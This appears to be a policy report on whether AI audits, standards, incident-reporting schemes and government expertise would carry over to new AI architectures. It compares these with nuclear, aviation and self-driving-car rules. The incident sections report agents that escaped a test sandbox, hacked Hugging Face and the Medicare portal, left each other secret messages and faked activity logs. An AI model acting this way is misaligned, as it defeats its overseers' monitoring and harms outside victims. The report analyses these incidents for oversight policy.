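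Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, but the developer still picks the auditor and can pick another one next year. Anyone with the right probe could measure the smoke from a chimney in Gujarat again, but nobody has an equivalent probe for the planner, so a second auditor could not easily repeat the first one's measurements.

A company can comply on paper for years while selling a dangerous product. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. The company filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before auditors came. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, when several hundred thousand women already had the implants. The auditors had checked the paperwork they were shown, but they would have learned more from a laboratory test of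 the gel.

Process rules still apply when the architecture changes, but they can't replace people who understand the new architecture. Suppose the planner's maker submits a risk assessment with the right headings, a signature and a date, which says the system could not help with a chemical weapon because it has never read any chemistry. An auditor who has spent her career on LLMs might accept this, but a chemist who had watched the planner handle glassware would not, because a criminal who already has a recipe may mainly need skilled help carrying it out.

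### Reactor rules written for one design

American nuclear licensing shows how a regulator with much more detailed rules can deal with the same problem. The country's commercial reactors are all light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. The basic licensing rules, known as Part 50, date from 1956, and a one-step alternative called Part 52 followed in 1989. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes both as largely tailored to large light-water reactors.

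Part 50's general design criteria are for water-cooled plants and emphasize containing coolant at high pressure, but many newer designs work differently. A reactor cooled by liquid sodium runs at close to atmospheric pressure. In some molten salt reactors the fuel is also liquid, so rules about the metal tubes around solid fuel don't apply.

Such reactors could be licensed under the old rules, as a sodium-cooled plant in Michigan and a helium-cooled one in Colorado were decades ago. But a developer had to go through the rules, argue that some made no sense for its design and request exemptions. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) says that exemptions have historically added time and cost. In 2018 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published guidance on adapting the design criteria, which helped but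 did not change the rules.

In January 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write a "technology-inclusive" framework by the end of 2027. NRC staff produced a first draft in 2023, but the industry complained that it was long, complicated and in places stricter than the old rules, and the commissioners had staff simplify it. According to the NRC's notice (2026), the proposed rule appeared on 31 October 2024, and the final rule, Part 53, appeared on 25 March 2026 and took effect on 29 April 2026. The NRC finished well before its deadline, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) points out, but more than seven years after Congress ordered the framework.

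Part 53 sets safety goals and lets applicants show how their design meets them. The main tool is probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each kind of accident would happen and how much harm it would do. In its simplest form,

total risk = Σ (frequency of accident i × harm from accident i)

If a pump fails once in 1,000 years and its backup fails one time in 100 when needed, both fail about once in 100,000 years, provided that one cause can't disable both. Engineers have decades of records for pumps in water-cooled plants but far fewer records for a new type of reactor, so the same calculation is less reliable there.

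Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by as much as half. But Perkins Coie warns that the first applicants will have no precedents to rely on and that important guidance is unfinished. Applicants may also keep using the old rules. A single technology-inclusive rule has not proved enough either. The NRC has since proposed another licensing framework for microreactors, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026).

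Edwin Lyman, a nuclear industry critic at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021) that regulators should not relax requirements for new designs without evidence from real operation, and he wanted prototypes first. Part 53 relaxes some requirements by dropping the separate assessment of aircraft impacts, allowing some plants to run without individually licensed operators, and letting applicants propose sites in more populated areas if the benefits to society outweigh the added risk. The NRC considers these changes safe because they depend on each design's risk analysis. Still, the rule became part of a presidential effort to speed up licensing. A government rewriting its AI rules for a new architecture would probably face similar pressure to loosen them.

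AI standards have one advantage in this comparison, because ISO/IEC 42001 is already technology-inclusive and nobody would need to spend seven years making it so. But the NRC can judge any reactor by the radiation dose that people nearby would receive in an accident. Engineers can calculate that dose in advance, and a given dose does the same harm whatever reactor it came from. AI auditors have no common measure of danger that they can use before an accident. Illinois counts deaths, injuries and property damage, but nobody can calculate these from the design of an LLM, let alone from that of the planner. An AI auditor therefore has to trust the developer's reasoning much more than a nuclear inspector does.

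### The continual learner and the composite system

Process standards suit the continual learner better than pre-release tests do, because they don't require a fixed version. ISO/IEC 42001 accounts for systems that go on learning. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* recommends monitoring, logs, retraining triggers and management reviews where continuous learning may change how a system behaves. The learner's maker could record each week's changes, name an engineer who may stop the learning, and return to an earlier copy if a trigger is reached.

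Choosing the trigger for a new risk assessment is hard. If the company promises one whenever the learner's weights have moved by more than 5 per cent in total, an auditor can easily check that it complied. But a small change in the weights might give the learner a dangerous skill without triggering an assessment, and the company might have to reassess after a large but harmless one. A trigger based on abilities would be better, though somebody would have to know which abilities to watch for. A certification body also normally returns only once a year, while the learner may change every day. Brundage's continuous level of assurance would suit such a learner much better.

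If 1,000 customers have copies of an AI system that learn separately, the maker may not be the right organisation to audit. ISO/IEC 42001 also applies to companies that use AI, so each customer could run its own management system. A hospital might do this well, but a shop with six employees probably wouldn't, and its copy could learn bad behaviour that nobody records.

Even if every part of the composite system were certified after an honest assessment, the whole would remain unassessed. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for suppliers and for dividing responsibility between partners, so the company that assembles the system should assess the whole. However, companies choose which activities a certificate covers. The assembler could get its customer support certified, leave out the assembled system, and still cite the standard on its website.

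California's auditor rules handle this fairly well, because they refer to an "AI system or model" and the report must state its scope. But if a user downloads the parts for free and connects them at home, there may be no company to audit. The makers of the parts could keep perfect records and still not know the combined system exists.

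## Incident reporting and classifications of harm

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, and they should be easy to carry over to a new architecture because people can recognise a death or a power cut whatever kind of machine caused it. However, a reporting scheme has three parts, and some carry over better than others. The channel determines who must tell whom, and how soon. The definition of a reportable event determines when the duty to report applies. The classification is the set of codes that officials use to count and compare events.

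Each part of an incident reporting system can fail while the others work. A company may have an office to report to and a 72-hour deadline, but not report an incident because nobody died. An authority may receive 500 prompt reports and learn little from them because the form has a code for financial loss but none for its cause.

### The main schemes

The broadest scheme comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a hazard. The framework has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory: title, description, supporting material,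 who is reporting, severity, type of harm, and how the AI system was connected to the event. It is a format for governments to adopt, so it sets no deadline. The OECD also runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news.

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors review them. Perset and colleagues describe two sets of codes the database uses. One has 70 items, mostly about harm, and the other has 18, covering a system's goal, its technology and the causes of its failure.

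In the EU AI Act, the definition of a "serious incident" depends only on the result. Article 3(49), in the text from Osborne Clarke, covers a malfunction or other incident that leads to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

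Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", as the European Commission explains. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reports to the AI Office. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody gets hurt, and its signatories promise a root-cause analysis.

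California, New York and Illinois share a narrower definition. Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces California's four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
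- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
- A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

| Scheme | Who tells whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Voluntary; anyone may report | None | 2025 |
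| AI Incident Database | Voluntary; anyone may report | None | 2020 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider tells national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Provider tells AI Office | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
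| California | Frontier developer tells Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York | Frontier developer tells the office in charge of the act | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Frontier developer tells emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | January 2027 |

In all three states, a developer must also warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts life in imminent danger. The reporting rules on Counsel Stack list only four items for California's form: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. IRMI, an insurance publisher, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* list the same four for New York and Illinois, so none of the three forms has a field for the cause.

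These duties apply only to developers of frontier models, which leaves out most of the test systems. California encourages but does not require reports about other foundation models.

### Harm codes and cause codes

Classifying incidents by harm should stay useful for longer than classifying them by cause. People who work with LLMs often describe failures as hallucinations (confident false statements), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) or prompt injections. If the video-trained planner drops a crate on somebody's foot, none of these labels fits, but "physical injury" does, because it applies whatever technology caused the injury.

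Stable harm codes also let officials compare injuries from year to year. Suppose a country records 40 serious injuries from AI in one year and 90 in the next, after AI planners replaced LLMs in many workplaces. The totals are comparable because both count serious injuries, even though most came from bad advice in the first year and from falling loads in the second. To tell whether the machines had become more dangerous, officials would also need to know how much people used them, and no AI scheme collects that information.

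The totals would hardly help an engineer prevent a repeat. Thirty thefts by AI systems could result from instructions hidden in e-mails, a badly chosen reward or stolen passwords, and each cause needs a different remedy. Without data on causes, an authority could see that thefts were increasing but would not know what to tell developers.

In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security test. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an automatically generated entry that does not represent the organisation's official view, records economic and reputational harm to a business. These harm codes would be the same if a person had used an AI tool to break in. The entry's explanation also describes a disruption of critical infrastructure, but its list of harms omits this, so even harm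 codes depend on who or what assigns them.

OpenAI's investigation found a possible cause in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit parts of their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken. Some were rewarded for this work, which can reinforce the behaviour. Other developers could use that finding immediately. It would also help the maker of the low-compute learner, which gets most of its skills from reward.

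Some causes carry over to other architectures. "Rewarded for an unintended method" applies to anything trained by reward, whereas "jailbreak" applies only to systems that refuse requests. The OECD framework uses similarly general categories for how an AI system can be connected to an incident, including direct cause, failure to act, human error and misuse. These categories would suit the planner, but they are too broad to show anyone what to repair. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may need extra guidelines to collect information about causes from people with privileged access.

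It seems best to keep the harm codes fixed, let officials revise the cause codes every year, and require a free-text account that somebody can recode later.

### Four invented incidents

The table classifies one imagined incident for each test system, using the OECD framework for the harm and the AI Incident Database's 18-item set for the cause.

| Incident | OECD codes | Cause codes | Left empty |
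|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: a warehouse robot pulls down a loaded shelf and kills a worker | Physical; serious incident; direct cause | Goal: move stock. Technology: may need a new label | Cause of failure |
| Low-compute learner: an accounting assistant moves £400,000 of clients' money to the wrong account | Economic; incident; direct cause | Goal: keep the account in credit. Technology: training by reward. Failure: badly chosen reward | Training data, because nobody stored any |
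| Continual learner: a hospital's copy learns to silence alarms that night staff ignore, and a patient suffers brain damage | Physical; serious incident; failure to act | Goal: sort alarms. Technology: continual learning | Version; steps to reproduce; cause of failure |
| Composite system: 60,000 homes lose power for six hours | Critical infrastructure; serious incident; direct cause | Goal: balance the grid. Technology: many kinds | Cause of failure, because no single part failed |

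A safety officer could fill in all seven required OECD fields for each incident without understanding the technology. She could fill in the cause codes only for the learning system, because its developer chose the reward and could check it.

The other causes are missing for different reasons. Nobody has a good method for working out why the planner acted as it did. In the hospital, the copy that silenced the alarm has kept learning, so the evidence may be gone before an investigator arrives. For a continual learner like this, a duty to save a copy within hours matters more than a 15-day reporting deadline. The blackout came from interactions among several components that each worked properly. The OECD framework has an optional field for interactions between AI systems, which would at least point an investigator towards the cause.

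Under California law, only the planner's maker might have to report, and only if the planner counts as a frontier model and the accident counts as a loss of control. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, they could cover the hospital and the power grid, but probably not the accounting assistant. In most countries, the authorities would learn of the warehouse death anyway because employers must report fatal accidents, though the accident form may have nowhere to record the software's role.

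### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI discovered this link on 20 July, according to its incident report, and announced it the next day. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

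California's reporting duty was the main one that could have applied, because the laws in New York and Illinois were not yet in force. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the incident against each category in the California law. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category remained. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to finish their task. The test exemption probably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception. The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk seemed hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

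California agreed. Jonathan Snow, of the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception easier to argue than it was in July. But when Mission Local asked the office afterwards, it still defended the narrow definition, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

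The EU duty may have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, if OpenAI had already placed it on the European market. The AI Act does not cover testing before release, so the unreleased model that took part was probably exempt. Neither OpenAI nor the AI Office appears to have said whether the company filed a report.

OpenAI's announcement came soon enough to meet every deadline in the table of schemes. The larger gap was that no clear duty required OpenAI to report earlier warning signs that involved no harm, such as the irregular activity that Mission Local reports it had noticed in May. The outside investigators depended on OpenAI's cooperation. They could study only 18 days, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its handling of the security failures.

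Prosecutors can also demand documents from a developer. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and California's opened an investigation. They could also use this power on the maker of the low-compute learner, but demanding documents is slower than receiving a report, and prosecutors do it only after they hear that something happened.

The deception category would fit a new architecture badly. Investigators could recognise deception partly because LLM agents had left messages that people can read. If the planner turned a camera to the wall before leaving its work area, a court would have to decide whether that was a deceptive technique or a clumsy movement. Some of Stephen Casper's questions about the breach would carry over better, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and what incentives the agents had. His question about whether OpenAI had used "helpful-only" models,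 which have no refusal training, makes sense only for systems that learn to refuse.

### The Medicare portal

The other case of 2026 had a much longer delay. In June, an OpenAI agent entered the Australian health portal, which belonged to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew by August and told the Australian government in September, at least two months after the intrusion. Going by the months alone, OpenAI may have waited anything from a day to two months after it knew.

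No AI reporting law seems to have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Australia's general rules on serious data breaches put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, which here was on the government's side. California's law would at most have required a report to the state's own emergency office and, without death or injury, again only if the event met the deception test. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied and OpenAI had learned of the intrusion on 31 August, its report would have been due by 3 September.

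The reporting channel failed here for a reason unrelated to the AI's architecture. Every binding AI scheme requires the developer to notify its regulator, but none clearly requires it to notify a victim abroad. A California authority might pass a report to the US federal government, which might pass it to the Australian government, but each step takes time and depends on goodwill. A duty to warn the victim directly would fix this for both LLMs and planners.

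It is hard to know how often such incidents happen. According to Mission Local, Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI had not disclosed a May incident in which its agents hijacked a German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee in California's Assembly, said in August that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the state's law. California's first public summary of reports is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

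### Reporting before the harm

Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report an event to depend on how much it would change what officials believe about AI risks. They would include events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety measures. This test would work with any architecture and would be most useful for a new one, since nearly everything about such a system would be unexpected. But "unexpected" is vague, and a developer could claim to have expected almost anything, so they would let a regulator refine the definition by rule.

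Earlier bills also covered some events without harm. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, reproduced by ETO AGORA, was vetoed by the governor in 2024. Its safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's earlier text of the RAISE Act used almost the same words, but New York dropped them when it adopted California's definition. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

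The condition "other than at the request of a user" suits a chatbot, which normally waits for a request. The low-compute learner picks many of its own goals, so much of its normal activity would meet this condition. Only the second condition, about increased risk, would distinguish that activity from an emergency. "Loss of control" is a better trigger in this respect. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, the federal FRONTIER Act would make it reportable even without harm, along with unauthorised access to weights and deception of the developer. Lau and colleagues report that a revised version would expand incident reporting further.

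Companies may object to the cost, and an authority could receive more trivial reports than it can handle. About 1,200 agents found the message board used during the Hugging Face breach. If each had produced one odd event a day, ten staff would each have had 120 reports to read daily. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic summaries for most events and rapid notice only for the worst. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, they worry that companies will assess risks less if doing so brings duties. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen the existing law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

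### Pilots and automated cars

American aviation has had a national channel for reporting near misses since the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but their airline had warned only its own pilots.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds it, but pilots send their reports to NASA, so they don't have to report violations to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes names from the reports. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected about two million in total.

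Even this system misses many events, and NASA describes its counts as a lower limit on the true number. In 2007 the Associated Press reported on a NASA telephone survey of about 24,000 pilots, which suggested that near collisions and runway incidents were at least twice as common as other monitoring systems showed. NASA had withheld the results, and officials doubted the method. Collecting data also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found more than 15,000 close encounters between airliners and helicopters in data from the previous three years.

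The reporting system has stayed in use through several generations of cockpit, from dials to computer screens, largely because pilots describe what happened in their own words and specialists add the codes afterwards. An AI version could work the same way, but anonymity would be harder to protect, because pilots work for many airlines while only a handful of companies build frontier models. A report from the small firm behind the low-compute learner might narrow its author down to one of three engineers.

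American rules for automated cars make reporting compulsory instead. Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems and 130 involving more fully automated vehicles. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, but it had many such cars on the road and they sent it crash data automatically, while other manufacturers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. The count therefore doesn't show that Tesla's cars were the most dangerous.

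Tesla also missed crashes. NHTSA found in 2024 that the company mostly received data when an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags fire in only 18 per cent of crashes that the police record. The maker of the planner would have the same difficulty with robots that work offline. If somebody assembled a composite system from free downloads, there might be nobody to receive its data.

Companies can also leave the most important fact out of a compulsory report. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise didn't mention the dragging in its first reports to NHTSA. The company later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. NHTSA could punish the omission because the accident was on video and clearly fell under the order.

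In early 2024 Tesla replaced most of the hand-written driving code in its Full Self-Driving software with a neural network trained on video. NHTSA did not have to rewrite its crash-reporting order, because the duty to report depends on the crash and on whether automation was on. A 2025 amendment to the order mainly reduced paperwork and extended the shortest deadline from one day to five. But Tesla has had its crash descriptions redacted from the published data as confidential, so an outside engineer can count the crashes before and after the change but can't tell whether the new software fails for different reasons.

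## How much of government technical expertise is specific to language models

Incident reports, audit findings and test results are of little use unless someone in government understands them. Much of the work of interpreting them falls to the technical staff that institutes have hired since 2023, who have so far worked mainly on LLMs. How well these staff could handle another kind of system depends on their specific jobs, which differ a great deal even within a single institute.

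### General, field-specific and tool-specific skill

In 1964 the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many employers, from specific training, which makes her more productive only at the firm that provides it. He wanted to explain who pays for training. A firm has little reason to pay for general skills, because a competitor can hire the worker once she has them.

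When the technology changes but the employer stays the same, it is more useful to divide skills slightly differently, into general, field-specific and tool-specific ones. A general skill, such as designing a fair experiment, helps in almost any technical job. A field-specific skill applies to one subject, such as virology, network security or machine learning. A tool-specific skill applies to one product or method. For example, someone who knows which instructions get the best results from a particular LLM may have to relearn this when the next version appears.

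Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, studied skills between Becker's two extremes, which they call task-specific. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker can use more of his old skill than one who becomes a baker. In their simplest model, every occupation mixes analytical and manual tasks, and β is the weight of the analytical ones. A worker who changes occupation then keeps

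share of skill kept = 1 − |β(old) − β(new)|

so a move from β = 0.75 to β = 0.5 preserves 75 per cent.

To test the idea, they combined the job histories of more than 100,000 German workers from 1975 to 2001 with surveys of what 30,000 employees did at work. Workers who lost their jobs and found new ones with similar tasks earned 12 per cent less than before. Those who had to move to an occupation with very different tasks lost almost three times as much. Among university graduates, task-specific skill accounted for at least 40 per cent of the wage growth that came from accumulated skill. The published version, *How general is human capital?* (2010), attributes up to 52 per cent of overall wage growth to it.

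These results suggest that an evaluator who switched from evaluating LLMs to evaluating the video-trained planner would lose little if most of her tasks stayed the same. However, wages are a poor measure of skill in a government institute. AISI pays researchers in fixed bands, so her pay would probably stay the same even if she needed a year to become useful again, and the institute would bear the loss.

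### The tasks of an institute's staff

An institute's staff do at least seven tasks. The table gives estimates of how useful someone who is good at each task today would be in work on the four test systems.

| Task | Video-trained planner | Low-compute learner | Continual learner | Composite system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment design and statistics | Useful | Useful | Useful, though each test may change the system | Useful |
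| Machine learning engineering | Mostly useful | Partly useful: unfamiliar training method | Mostly useful | Partly useful: some parts are not neural networks |
| Threat expertise in biology and cyber | Useful in biology; little to do in cyber | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Eliciting abilities through prompts | Useless | Partly useful: may respond differently | Useful | Useful only on parts that take language |
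| Interpreting text reasoning | Useless | Doubtful | Useful, but needs frequent checks | Useful only on parts that write |
| Negotiating with developers | Useful | Useful, but without the contacts | Useful | Useful, but with many suppliers |
| Advising ministers | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |

Elicitation depends only partly on language. The AI Safety Institute's 2025 *Research Scientist* advertisement describes a team that gets the best performance out of models by prompting, scaffolding (embedding the model in a larger system, for example with tools) and fine-tuning. A person who had only written prompts could not do this with the planner, but a colleague who had trained models by reward could let it practise for a week in a simulated laboratory and measure how much it improved.

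Something similar is true of interpreting a model's reasoning. Staff on the AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team compare how easily an overseer can monitor different models by reading their written reasoning, according to the institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement. The planner writes nothing, so an overseer couldn't monitor it this way. But the team also uses probes, which are small classifiers that detect a particular state from activity inside a network. An engineer could train a probe on the planner if she had enough recorded examples of the behaviour she wanted to detect. A probe that worked on the continual learner in March might fail in April because the network had changed.

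Threat expertise should keep its value longest. The AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team includes virologists and bacteriologists, according to its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* advertisement, and their knowledge of pathogens doesn't depend on how an AI is built. According to NIST, cyber experts at the US centre relate models' abilities to the techniques real attackers use. These experts would have little to assess in the planner, which can't write code, but plenty in the other three systems.

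Statisticians would have the most trouble with the continual learner, because it learns from every test it takes. People also get better at a test by taking it, and psychologists' usual remedies, such as control groups and equivalent versions of the test, would probably help.

An official who negotiates with developers would keep her skill, but her contacts would be of little use if an unknown firm built the new system. Advising ministers depends even less on the technology. The AI Security Institute (AISI) employs strategy and delivery advisers to translate research for policymakers, and its *Strategy and Delivery Adviser* advertisement describes theirs as "a profession unique to AISI". They need to know how Whitehall works, which a new architecture would not change.

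Language tasks take up very different amounts of time in different jobs. Suppose an evaluator spends 40 per cent of her week on prompts and written reasoning, and the planner requires neither. The German formula, applied to language tasks instead of analytical ones, gives 1 − |0.4 − 0|, so she keeps 60 per cent of her skill. A programme manager who spends 5 per cent of her week on these tasks keeps 95 per cent. The model is crude, because even the remaining tasks would require some new knowledge, but it shows why an average for a whole institute would hide large differences between jobs.

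### What the advertisements ask for

AISI's job advertisements are some evidence of how much the institute insists on LLM experience. The count below covers six advertisements from the summer of 2026: the Model Transparency and biological models posts, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* and *Strategy & Delivery Adviser*. Each requirement or desired quality in the main list counts as one item, excluding optional extras, security clearance and working hours.

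| Post | Items | Items that name LLMs | Other items that name frontier AI, AI agents or Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Transparency (scientist and engineer) | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Biological models scientist | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Security engineer | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Programme manager, cyber | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Programme manager, chem-bio | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Strategy and delivery adviser | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 2 | 6 |

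Only 2 of the 45 items (4 per cent) mention language models. Including the items that in practice refer mostly to LLMs raises the share to 18 per cent. The rest are requirements such as sound Python code, good judgement about experiments and the ability to explain results.

The sample probably makes AISI look less dependent on LLMs than it is. It leaves out the red teams, whose members try to break models' safeguards, and it has no posts from the US centre or the EU AI Office. Only two of the six advertisements are for people who study models, and one of those requires LLM experience for both of its roles. A single LLM requirement can also rule out an applicant who meets all the others, although AISI encourages people who are unsure to apply anyway. The advertisements also describe people when they are hired, before daily work has made them more specialised in the way Williamson describes.

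Job requirements also vary between posts and over time. The AI Security Institute's 2025 advertisement *Research Scientist/Research Engineer- Safeguards* made knowledge of frontier model architecture a selection criterion, whereas another of its advertisements, from early 2026, listed experience with LLMs only as an advantage. In a February 2026 notice, NIST said the US centre's Applied Systems team wanted experience of evaluating AI systems and a record of peer-reviewed research. For a senior post on the Frontier Assessment team, NIST asked for advanced expertise in either machine learning or software engineering.

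The biological models post may be the most encouraging of the six. Its holder will evaluate systems that predict the structure of molecules or design new ones. NIST says the US centre has also recruited people to evaluate biological models. Some of these systems use transformers, but they work with molecules instead of human language. Both institutes are therefore already getting practice with AI that can't be questioned in plain English, though these models are narrow and don't act on their own.

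### What the leaders did before LLMs

Several of the institutes' best-known scientists first became known for work in other fields. Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at the US centre, previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His doctorate was in theoretical computer science. In 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. Developers later used the same method to make LLMs follow instructions, so using it on the planner would only mean applying it to video and movement again.

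Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, wrote simulation software for Pixar and later worked on automated theorem proving at Google before he turned to AI safety. According to AISI, the alignment team he leads has included complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are for any computer. AISI's research directors have included Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist who studies human decisions, and Yarin Gal, known for methods that let neural networks estimate their own uncertainty.

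These careers show that very good researchers can move into LLMs from other fields, but they are weaker evidence that today's staff could switch from LLMs to something else. Anyone senior enough to lead a team in 2026 probably began before there were many LLMs to work on, whereas a researcher who graduated in 2024 may have studied only LLMs. We also don't hear about the people who tried to switch and failed.

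### How quickly technical skills lose value

In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) used 22.7 million American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019 to measure how quickly employers' skill requirements change. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had been absent, or less than a twentieth as common, in 2007. They counted a skill as obsolete if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had disappeared or become five times rarer by 2019.

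Computing staff had to learn a lot between 2007 and 2019, but most of what they already knew stayed in demand. In 2019, 47 per cent of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with less than 20 per cent in education or law. Only about 16 per cent of the computer and mathematical advertisements in 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. That figure overstates the loss, because an advertisement counted if just one of its skills became obsolete, and the average advertisement in the whole data set lists nine.

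Deming and Noray also explain why experience adds less to pay in a fast-changing field. In their model, a worker's earnings in year t are

w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

where w is the career's rate of pay, H is what she learned at university, a is what she learns each year at work, and Δ is the share of tasks that are new each year. Suppose H is 10 and a is 2, so that by the sixth year she has learned twice as much as she started with. If 5 per cent of tasks are new each year, she earns 55 per cent more than at the start. If 10 per cent are new, she earns only 18 per cent more. An architecture shift would resemble a single year in which Δ was close to 1 for a prompt specialist and close to 0 for a virologist.

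Deming and Noray cite a study by Horton and Tambe, who found that demand for Adobe Flash, once the standard software for animated web pages, collapsed after Apple announced it would no longer support it. Programmers who worked with Flash didn't lose wages, because they soon learned other tools. This is encouraging for people whose expertise is in prompting language models. But the tools that replaced Flash already existed, with manuals, courses and colleagues who knew them, whereas a new kind of AI might have none of these at first.

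The American and German findings both describe whole labour markets. Job advertisements also show what employers want, which may differ from what their staff can do. Government researchers who read new papers as part of their job probably adapt faster than the average programmer, but neither study tested that.

### Habits that could mislead

Experience with LLMs could do harm if staff applied its lessons to a system that works differently. For instance, evaluators learn that an LLM that can carry out a difficult procedure can usually describe it too, because it learned the procedure from descriptions. The low-compute learner acquired its skills by trying things out, so it might be able to do something dangerous without being able to explain it. An evaluator used to LLMs might take the poor explanation as a sign that the learner was harmless.

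Experiments with chess players suggest this worry is reasonable. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) gave strong players a position with two ways to win, a familiar one and a shorter, less familiar one. The players found the familiar win and then said they were looking for a better one, but an eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the first. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar win no longer worked, the players found the shorter one. In related experiments, the effect was weaker in the best players.

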